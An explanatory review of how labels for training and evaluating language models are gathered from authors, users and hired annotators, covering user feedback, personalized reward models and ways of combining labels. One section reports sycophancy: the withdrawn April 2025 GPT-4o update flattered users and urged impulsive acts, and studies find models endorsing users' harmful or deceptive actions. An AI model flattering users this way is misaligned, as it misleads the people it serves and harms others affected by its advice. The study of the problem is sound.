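| Labelers | Accuracy compared with typical crowdworkers | Cost compared with typical crowdworkers |
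|---|---|---|
| Best crowdworkers | 19% higher | 5 times |
| Microsoft employees | 24% higher | 8 times |
| GPT-4 | 28% higher | One-twentieth |

Training and close supervision seem to have helped outsiders considerably, and GPT-4 did better still. But the researchers had chosen GPT-4's instructions by checking which version best matched searchers' labels. In a related experiment, they reworded one set of instructions in 42 ways, and the model's kappa with the people who had written the search topics ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. The wording didn't show in advance which version would do well. Outside labels could replace most of the searchers' labels, but only because the company had some searchers' labels to test them against. The table gives only relative accuracy, so it doesn't show how often even the best labelers were wrong.

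Users also volunteer judgments when they complain about a chatbot's answer or correct it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 such messages from real conversations. They had two language models revise the original answers, with and without seeing the user's message, and a third model judged whether each revision dealt with the complaint. Seeing the message raised the share of revisions that did so from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller one.

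A revision written in response to a complaint has an advantage on this test. The judge also agreed poorly with a human check of 63 examples (kappa of 0.24). In a cleaner experiment, the researchers inserted known errors into good answers. Feedback raised the larger model's success from 86 to 96 percent and the smaller one's from 43 to 78 percent. The judge agreed well with people in this experiment (kappa of 0.81). However, a language model wrote the feedback with information about what the errors were.

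Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the real conversations in which only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem. They had a strong language model compare the two revisions. Like a hired annotator, it was given the user's request but not the complaint. It chose the fixed answer only 34 percent of the time when the larger model had written the revisions, and 54 percent when the smaller one had. Developers who rely on such judges may therefore conclude that user feedback is useless even when it has improved the answers.

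### Careless users

Users who know what they want may still click without reading. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, but nobody pays the user to choose carefully. The developer also can't easily insert test questions with known answers, because users write their own requests.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose having a stronger and a weaker model write the two responses. Careful users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while careless ones will choose it about half the time. Each user has an attentiveness between 0 and 1:

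probability of choosing the stronger model = 0.5 + attentiveness × (share of people who prefer it − 0.5)

If 74 percent of people prefer the stronger model's responses, a fully attentive user chooses them 74 percent of the time, a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 does so 62 percent of the time, and a user who clicks at random does so 50 percent of the time. The method estimates attentiveness from each user's past choices, much as the Dawid-Skene method estimates annotators' error rates. The developer then discards the choices of users who seem careless.

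In Cai and Li's experiments, a model trained without the choices of the least attentive fifth of users beat its untrained version 64 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the data. That was 1 to 6 percentage points more often than a model trained on everyone's choices did. But the researchers simulated all 400 users with a reward model and random clicks that followed the formula above, so the results show only that the method works if people behave as it assumes.

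Real users may have good reasons to prefer the weaker model. Someone who likes short, plain answers might regularly choose them over the stronger model's long ones, and the method would classify this person as a random clicker. The method assumes that attentive users all prefer the stronger model equally often, although Cai and Li suggest grouping users when this isn't true. Without such grouping, the filter could remove people with unusual preferences, and outside annotators are likely to miss those preferences too.

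### Learning each user's preferences

A developer can try to preserve such differences with a personalized reward model, which scores the same response differently for different users. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain that most of these models receive a user's earlier choices as extra text. They found that the models fail to pick up which response the user preferred in each pair. Their alternative uses those choices to adjust a set of temporary weights for each user.

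A language model can also summarize a user's history as a short description of their interests and style, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) does to prepare training data. Such summaries can be wrong. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model extract lasting facts about users from real conversations and hired annotators to check them. Annotators most often doubted a supposed fact because the model had generalized from too little evidence. For example, it concluded from a single translation request that someone "is learning French".

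An AI system can also learn from what users say next. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses their follow-up messages to rewrite unsatisfactory answers, then trains the chatbot to prefer the rewritten versions. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewriting. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method recalculates how likely the chatbot would have been to write each word if it had seen the complaint beforehand. Training then makes a word more likely if its probability rose and less likely if it fell. One model's score on a standard test of chatbot answers rose from 49.3 to 51.9 after training on 14,000 real conversations. But the researchers used only simulated people to test whether the method could adapt to individual users.

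Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalization on the people whose preferences had trained the models. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had talked with chatbots and rated their responses for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them returned to compare four versions of a small language model without knowing which was which:

| Version | Chosen as best after one response | Average rating after a conversation, compared with the original model |
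|---|---|---|
| Trained with the person's own ratings identified | 31.8% | 5.8 points higher |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% | 4.3 points higher |
| Original model | 22.0% | |
| Original or larger model, given a description of the person | 17.7% | 3.6 points lower |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's ratings, and tailoring the model to each person added only about 1.5 points on the 0 to 100 rating scale. This may mean that people largely want the same things from a chatbot. But each person had given only about 46 ratings, which may be too few to learn what is distinctive about them. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the model trained on everyone's ratings may already have adapted somewhat to individuals, if they raised the same topics as before. Descriptions did poorly largely because of shorter responses, and stronger models might use such descriptions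 better.

The same experiment gives a reason to distrust tests on simulated users. GPT-4o simulated each participant from that person's profile and ranked the participant's real conversations. It chose the participant's favorite 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This fell to 32 percent when the simulated users held their own conversations. The participants were not perfectly consistent either, and ranked their highest-rated model first only 69 percent of the time.

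### The argument for users

The case for learning from users can be set out in steps:

1. People know what they wanted from their own requests.
2. Anyone else has to guess, and guessing adds errors.
3. People should speak for themselves about their own lives.
4. A chatbot should therefore learn from its users which responses are better.

People usually know what they wanted, but they can't always tell whether they got it. A user who asks whether a mole is dangerous wants a correct answer but may not know which of two answers is correct. A doctor who has never met the user could judge that better. When the user asks for a message to their sister, their own knowledge matters much more.

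Evidence from chatbots and search engines suggests that outsiders make errors when they guess. So does Ma and colleagues' finding that outsiders matched users' answers about their own feelings less than half the time. But a careful outsider's guess can be more accurate than a user's careless click, so a developer can't assume that a label is better just because it came from the user.

The claim that people should speak for themselves is a moral one, and it would hold even if outsiders guessed perfectly. Many people seem to agree with it. Participants in a study by Kirk and colleagues rated the acceptability of different ways to personalize a chatbot. Methods that ask people for their judgments or preferences averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or demographics averaged 53. However, under this claim users have authority only over their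 own affairs, and a message about a wedding also concerns the sister.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that users choose the response that is better for them. A user can choose a flattering answer and later regret following its advice.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. AI researchers call excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy.

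OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and likely to please users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem.

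Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began the release on April 24 and completed it the next day. By April 27 it could see the model was misbehaving, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

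OpenAI had used user approval both in training and in the test before release. If people like flattery, training on their approval will increase it, and a test that measures approval won't catch the problem. But OpenAI did not report how much of the sycophancy the new signal caused. Users also helped reveal the problem, since OpenAI monitored their feedback, among other things, after the release.

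*PRISM-X* provides more direct evidence that training on ratings encourages flattery. A language model scored four versions for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, and the two trained on people's ratings scored 0.5 points higher than the other two. After the researchers accounted for length and other traits, each additional point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher. By that estimate, the added sycophancy accounts for about one of the four to six rating points by which the trained versions beat the original. Each additional point for concrete, specific answers went with a rating increase more than twice as large, so people were not rewarding flattery alone.

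A defender of user feedback can reply that this is a reason to ask users later, not to ask someone else. Kirk and colleagues' participants gave all their ratings in sessions that averaged 52 minutes, and they might have judged some of the flattering advice differently after trying to follow it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a good reply to the objection that people approve of things they later regret, but it assumes that the user is the one who suffers from a bad answer.

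### People who never get to rate the answer

If a chatbot tells someone that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault, the sister may suffer for it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or other harm. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a single exchange with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

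Participants in the 2025 preprint, which covered two of the experiments, nevertheless rated the sycophantic responses higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. The researchers measured what people said they would do, so some participants may have apologized to the other person anyway. But even a user who is still satisfied a year later may have treated someone badly, and that person has no way to rate the response.

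Users' ratings also leave out people who don't use chatbots and people who tried one and gave up. Those who use a chatbot most have the most chances to rate it. Zhang and colleagues note that in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, a large proportion of users talk only about coding. PRISM's participants came from many countries but were still disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking, and only about a third returned for the second study. A chatbot trained on such ratings may suit the people who gave them while applying their preferences to everyone.

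### What hired annotators add

Annotators have less reason than the user to reward flattery, because the chatbot isn't flattering them. They can also consider the sister's interests without having taken sides in the quarrel. A developer can give annotators a shared set of rules, check whether they follow the rules and retrain those who don't, none of which is practical with millions of users. The expert testers at OpenAI had a similar advantage because they knew how the company wanted the model to behave, though they also talked with it themselves, as users do.

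Annotators bring their own values to the labels, as Sap and colleagues found for offensive posts. Developers also influence the labels through their instructions and hiring. According to Buyl and colleagues, Anthropic largely let crowdworkers on an early project use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that diverse judgments would compensate for lighter checking. Relying on annotators' intuitions gives a small group of strangers considerable influence. OpenAI, on another early project, selected annotators partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers, a method that makes the labels reflect the staff's views.

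Even detailed rules leave a lot to the annotator's judgment. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a tired user who is having trouble concentrating and asks for advice. Annotators may choose different answers depending on whether they care most about accuracy, referring the user to an expert or calming the user, and the dataset records their choices but not their reasons.

The researchers measured how often this happens using 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "respect human rights", and two public datasets of people's choices between chatbot responses. GPT-4o judged which response, if either, each principle favored. In about 15 to 20 percent of pairs, at least two principles favored different responses, so the annotator had to decide which mattered more. In other pairs, no principle favored either response, so the annotator's choice had no basis in the list.

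Annotators also chose against the principles when there was no conflict between them, in 28.9 percent of such cases in a dataset from Anthropic and 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. Nobody had given the annotators this list of principles. A pair of responses counted as having no conflict even if one principle favored a response and the other 20 favored neither, so an annotator could have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o's readings may also have been wrong. When GPT-4o chose between the responses, it went against the principles less than 1 percent of the time, which suggests that the test partly measures agreement with GPT-4o.

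The finding that principles often conflict also depends on GPT-4o's readings, but it could hold even if the annotators made no mistakes. The wording of the question affected how they resolved these conflicts. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators said which response was better overall, more helpful and safer. Buyl and colleagues inferred a ranking of the principles from each set of choices. The helpfulness ranking reversed the order of about 26 percent of the pairs of principles in the overall ranking, and the safety ranking reversed about 32 percent. A developer who asks only about safety will therefore get different values from the same dataset than one who asks which response is better overall.

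It is less clear how far annotators' priorities reach the finished chatbot. On Anthropic's dataset, the researchers' reward models reversed only 14 to 21 percent of the pairs, but the language models trained with them reversed 44 to 71 percent. The test may explain some of this, since it had the language models choose between two responses. One model went against agreed principles about two-thirds of the time even before it was trained with a reward model. Guessing would give about half, so the model may have had trouble with the format of the question.

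A study may also hire very few annotators. In Zhang and colleagues' main study of facts about users, three people judged 1,983 statements. Three people can check whether a conversation supports a statement, but they can't represent what the public thinks is polite or fair.

### One choice, three questions

Someone may prefer the apology to the plain message because they think that this user wants to apologize, that people ought to apologize for missing a sister's wedding, or that the plain message would hurt the sister. The reward model receives the same label in each case, although different people are best placed to judge each of these claims.

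To learn what a particular user wants, developers should ask that user, ideally after the user has had time to see how the response worked out. The answer should mostly affect what the chatbot writes for that user. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model sort users' complaints by whether they should apply to everyone who made the same request, and it judged that only 48 percent should. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has a real preference, but a chatbot trained to apply it to everyone would give vegan recipes to people who had asked only for pasta.

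A community's members are the people to ask about what it accepts. Declining a wedding invitation by text message would be normal in some families and an insult in others. One user can report what their own family expects but may be mistaken about the wider community, and an annotator in another country may not know at all. A developer therefore needs to decide which community is relevant and ask many of its members. Averaging the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries, as in *PRISM-X*, may produce a chatbot that most of them like, but it doesn't reveal what any one of their communities considers acceptable. A reader can't reliably work out those norms from one person's messages either.

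The user has no special authority on whether a response harms someone else. If the message invents an illness as an excuse, the user may be pleased with it, and other people in their community may tell such lies too. The sister is affected and has her own claim to a say, but she isn't there to consult. An annotator can try to judge on her behalf, preferably with rules that people in her position helped write. When the possible harm is physical or financial, the annotator may also need expert knowledge.

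Developers can ask these questions separately, since a company like OpenAI already trains on several reward signals at once. They then have to decide how much each answer counts when the answers conflict.

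## How can author labels and outside labels be combined?

How much a label should count depends on how often the people who give it are wrong. Authors and outside readers usually make mistakes for different reasons. An author may lie or misremember, while a reader may lack a fact that the author took for granted. If both answer the same question, such as whether a post was a joke, researchers can learn more from the two labels together than from either one. But they first need evidence that the labels measure the same thing.

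### Two traits and two methods

Psychologists have long had this problem with personality ratings, since a score for cheerfulness depends partly on how cheerful the person is and partly on how cheerfulness is measured. For example, raters who like someone tend to rate them highly on everything, which is called the halo effect. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to separate the two influences. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations between the scores.

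In one of their examples, 124 men training as clinical psychologists rated their own personalities. Three teammates who had lived with each man for six days rated him too. Two of the traits, assertiveness and cheerfulness, give six correlations:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Own assertiveness and teammates' assertiveness ratings | 0.46 |
| Own cheerfulness and teammates' cheerfulness ratings | 0.24 |
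| Own assertiveness and teammates' cheerfulness ratings | 0.36 |
| Own cheerfulness and teammates' assertiveness ratings | 0.09 |
| Own assertiveness and own cheerfulness ratings | 0.23 |
| Teammates' assertiveness and teammates' cheerfulness ratings | 0.37 |

If both methods measure a trait, their scores for it should agree, and should agree more than scores for two different traits do. Assertiveness passes this test, because its correlation of 0.46 is higher than all four correlations between the two traits. Cheerfulness fails, because teammates' ratings of a man's cheerfulness were more closely related to how assertive he considered himself than to how cheerful he considered himself. With only 124 men, this difference could be due to chance, but a researcher who looked only at the correlation of 0.24 for cheerfulness would have seen what looks like modest evidence that both methods detect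 it, and would have missed the problem.

The same design works for texts, with emotions as the traits and authors and readers as the methods. If authors' ratings of their own anger correlate as strongly with readers' ratings of sadness as with readers' ratings of anger, readers can tell that the authors are upset, but not that they are angry. Kajiwara and colleagues' dataset would allow this test because writers and readers rated the same eight emotions on the same scale, but the reported agreement figures compare each emotion only with itself.

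Campbell and Fiske also expect traits to relate to one another in the same way whichever method researchers use. However, *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (Nakagawa, Kitada and Iyatomi, 2022) found that in a larger version of Kajiwara and colleagues' dataset, writers often reported several strong emotions in one post, whereas readers tended to perceive only one.

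The design also explains why agreement between an author and a reader is better evidence than agreement between two readers. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring something, and validity as agreement between very different ways. Two crowdworkers who read the same post use nearly the same method. In the personality study, staff psychologists' ratings of assertiveness correlated 0.71 with teammates' ratings but only 0.48 with the men's ratings of themselves. Staff and teammates were both judging from the outside, though the staff had also seen the teammates' ratings.

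Campbell and Fiske suggest three possible explanations when two methods fail to agree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The third could apply to trust, on which Kajiwara and colleagues' writers and readers hardly agreed, because feeling trust and sounding trustful may be different qualities. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly warn against treating differences between methods as mere error, since who gives a rating may be as meaningful as what they are rating.

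### Weighing an author's claim against readers' votes

When the labels do answer the same question, Bayes' rule shows how to combine them. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 hostile-looking posts are jokes. A researcher asks the authors about them anonymously. Joking authors say so 95 percent of the time, which makes 285 true claims. Five percent of the other 700 authors falsely say "joke", which adds 35. If an author says "joke", then:

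probability of a joke = 285 / (285 + 35) = 0.89

Now a platform asks the same question and suspends anyone who wasn't joking. Joking authors answer as before, but 60 percent of the others now say "joke", which makes 420 false claims:

probability of a joke = 285 / (285 + 420) = 0.40

The penalty has made the claim to have been joking much weaker evidence, even though joking authors are as honest as before. It weakens an admission less. If an author says "not a joke", the probability that the text was a joke is 2 percent without the penalty and 5 percent with it, since joking authors rarely say this in either case.

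Next, three readers label the post, and all three say "not a joke". Each reader says "joke" for 70 percent of real jokes and 20 percent of other posts, so a "not a joke" vote has a probability of 0.3 for a joke and 0.8 for anything else. If the readers make their errors independently, each vote multiplies the numbers above by these probabilities. Without the penalty, this gives:

jokes: 285 × 0.3³ = 7.7

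other posts: 35 × 0.8³ = 17.9

probability of a joke = 7.7 / (7.7 + 17.9) = 0.30

The three votes have canceled the author's claim and returned the probability to where it started. But if all three readers missed the joke because they lacked the same fact, their votes may carry only one reader's worth of information:

| Evidence | Probability of a joke, no penalty | Probability of a joke, penalty |
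|---|---|---|
| Author says "joke" | 89% | 40% |
| Three readers also say "not a joke", counted as one vote | 75% | 20% |
| Three readers also say "not a joke", counted as three votes | 30% | 3% |

Without the penalty, whether the post is probably a joke depends on how independent the readers are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for language models that judged whether one text followed from another. One formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

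independent votes = votes / (1 + (votes − 1) × correlation)

The Kohli study used nine models from seven families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on about 5 percent of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. If the three readers' errors were as correlated as the models' errors, their votes would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, and the probabilities in the example would be roughly 61 and 12 percent.

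*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) proves that a method that assumes judges err independently can keep making errors however many judges vote, even if each judge is better than chance. Such a method counts the judges' shared errors as strong evidence.

A real project would have to estimate the rates in this calculation. Suppose anonymous surveys suggest that 30 percent of such posts are jokes and that joking authors say so 95 percent of the time, but 70.5 percent of authors who face the penalty say "joke". Then the share of non-joking authors who falsely say "joke" must be (0.705 − 0.285) / 0.70 = 60 percent. This works only if the surveyed posts are similar to those facing the penalty and people answer the survey honestly. The Dawid-Skene method could treat the author as one more annotator and would need no survey, but it would still treat mistakes that readers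 share as correct.

### Datasets that keep both labels

Researchers can weigh labels in this way only if the dataset keeps author and outside labels in separate fields. Kajiwara and colleagues' dataset does this, as does the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, which *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* used. In both datasets, authors and outsiders used the same scale, so differences between their labels are not just due to different scales.

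Bagdon and colleagues recorded much more. Each post's author described the event behind it and said how confidently they remembered it, what context a reader would need, why they had posted and whom they had wanted to reach. These details help show where information was lost. Some of the loss happened during writing, because authors often left out negative emotions they had felt, though they rarely expressed emotions they had not felt. Readers' descriptions of an event resembled one another more than they resembled the author's, which suggests that readers often shared the same misunderstanding, so their answers should not be counted as independent votes.

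How much a project loses by using the wrong kind of label depends on the task. *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood* (Chang, Cheng and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) surveyed more than 16,000 people about comments on public Facebook pages. Commenters said whether they had meant to share or seek facts or opinions, and people who had replied to a comment said what they thought its author was trying to do. The researchers trained small models on each set of answers and tested both on authors' intentions. Training on the repliers' answers lowered the scores by only 3.4 percent on average, and hardly at all for opinion sharing. A project that wants to tell facts from opinions may therefore do fairly well with perceived meanings. The loss would be much larger for a label such as how agitated a speaker feels, which outsiders' ratings did not capture.

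Repliers take part in the conversation, so they are closer to being addressees than hired annotators are. However, too few people responded for Chang and colleagues to get answers from both the author and the replier about the same comment. They could compare only overall averages, which were higher for perceived opinion sharing than for intended opinion sharing (3.8 against 3.4 on a five-point scale). Even identical averages would not have shown that repliers understood authors. If half of all comments were meant to share opinions, and repliers saw opinions only in the other half, the averages would match although every comment was misread. To get both labels for each comment, a project could recruit pairs of friends who agree in advance to label their own conversations.

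A project can also ask authors to explain and rephrase their texts, as the iSarcasm survey did. To help explain a disagreement between an author and the original readers, new readers could see the text with the author's rephrasing and say whether the text could reasonably mean that. If they say yes, the original readers probably lacked information. If they say no, the author may have expressed the idea badly or given the wrong label.

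Matching annotators to the author by age, gender and race is less promising, since it barely helped in Li and colleagues' study. Annotators who know about the event behind a post may be more useful, because readers in Bagdon and colleagues' study did better when they understood the event.

Finally, authors can contest a label after someone else has assigned it, as users do when they explain a post in an appeal to Meta. A claim to have been joking is stronger evidence if the user backs it with something a reviewer can check, such as an earlier message that sets up the joke, because someone who wasn't joking would find that harder to supply. The first label should stay in the dataset even if the appeal succeeds, because it records how one reader took the post.

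### Predicting the gap

Once a dataset has both author and outside labels, researchers can train a program to predict the difference between them. Nakagawa and colleagues did this for anger. They defined a "hidden-anger" sentence as one where the writer's anger rating was at least two points above the readers' average on a scale from 0 to 3. In one example, the writer ordered a hamburger at McDonald's, and the staff said there were none. The writer bought a cheeseburger instead, while thinking that this couldn't be true. The writer rated their anger 2, and all three readers rated it 0.

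Their program, based on BERT, found 314 of the 493 hidden-anger sentences in the test data. Given one such sentence and one other, it would score the hidden-anger sentence higher 77 percent of the time, which is better than chance. The researchers don't report how many other sentences it wrongly flagged. They also split the sentences into training and test data at random, so the same writers probably appeared in both, and the program may partly have learned to recognize people who often report anger.

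Nakagawa and colleagues say that many of the detected sentences make sense once someone points out the anger. This is encouraging, but anger is easier to see in a sentence when you already know the writer's answer.

*Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), describes newer programs that predict how much annotators will disagree with one another. A similar program could predict disagreement between authors and readers. Another approach is to predict each label separately and calculate the chance of a misunderstanding. Suppose one model estimates a 90 percent chance that the author was joking, and another estimates that 30 percent of readers will think so. If the two estimates are independent, a random reader will be wrong in two cases, when a joke looks serious or a serious remark looks like a joke:

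0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The difference between the two estimates is 60 points, which is close to this result. But if both estimates had been 50 percent, the difference would be zero and the chance of a misunderstanding would still be 50 percent. A small difference therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will understand.

Misunderstandings may also make discussions less civil. Chang and colleagues studied comments whose authors meant to share a fact rather than an opinion, and used a program to estimate how likely other people were to see an opinion. After they controlled for incivility in the first comment and the reply, among other things, an increase of one standard deviation in this estimate was associated with an increase of 0.30 standard deviations in the incivility of the later discussion.

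The program's estimate was based on both the comment and the reply, so an argumentative but polite reply could have raised the estimate and also started the quarrel. Six annotators who judged only the first comment gave a similar result, but with a small difference. Median incivility was 0.09 after comments they labeled as opinions and 0.07 after those they labeled as facts.

Both teams suggest using such predictions to prevent misunderstandings. For example, a platform could warn people, before they post, that readers may mistake a fact for an opinion. Neither team tested whether a warning would help, and Chang and colleagues say that user studies should come first. A dataset project could also use the predictions to cut the cost of collecting author labels, by asking authors only about the texts that readers are most likely to misread.

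### When the labels answer different questions

All of these methods assume that the author and the readers are labeling the same thing. In the customer-service chats, both labels could be correct when a customer typed "thanks" without feeling grateful. Averaging them would give a moderate gratitude score, which would be wrong for both the message and the customer's feelings.

The calculation for jokes can go wrong in the same way. Some readers might say "not a joke" because they think nobody should joke about the subject. If they would say this equally often about jokes and sincere attacks, their votes would not be evidence of the author's intention, and the probability should stay at 89 percent. A researcher who treated them as ordinary votes would mistakenly lower it to 30 percent.

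A predicted gap is also hard to interpret if the two groups answered different questions. Kajiwara and colleagues' readers rated the emotions they received from a post, so a reader could have known that the hamburger customer was annoyed and still rated the anger 0. Nakagawa and colleagues' program may therefore pick out some posts that readers understood. Bagdon and colleagues asked readers to guess the author's answers, so a difference in their data is more likely to be a misunderstanding.
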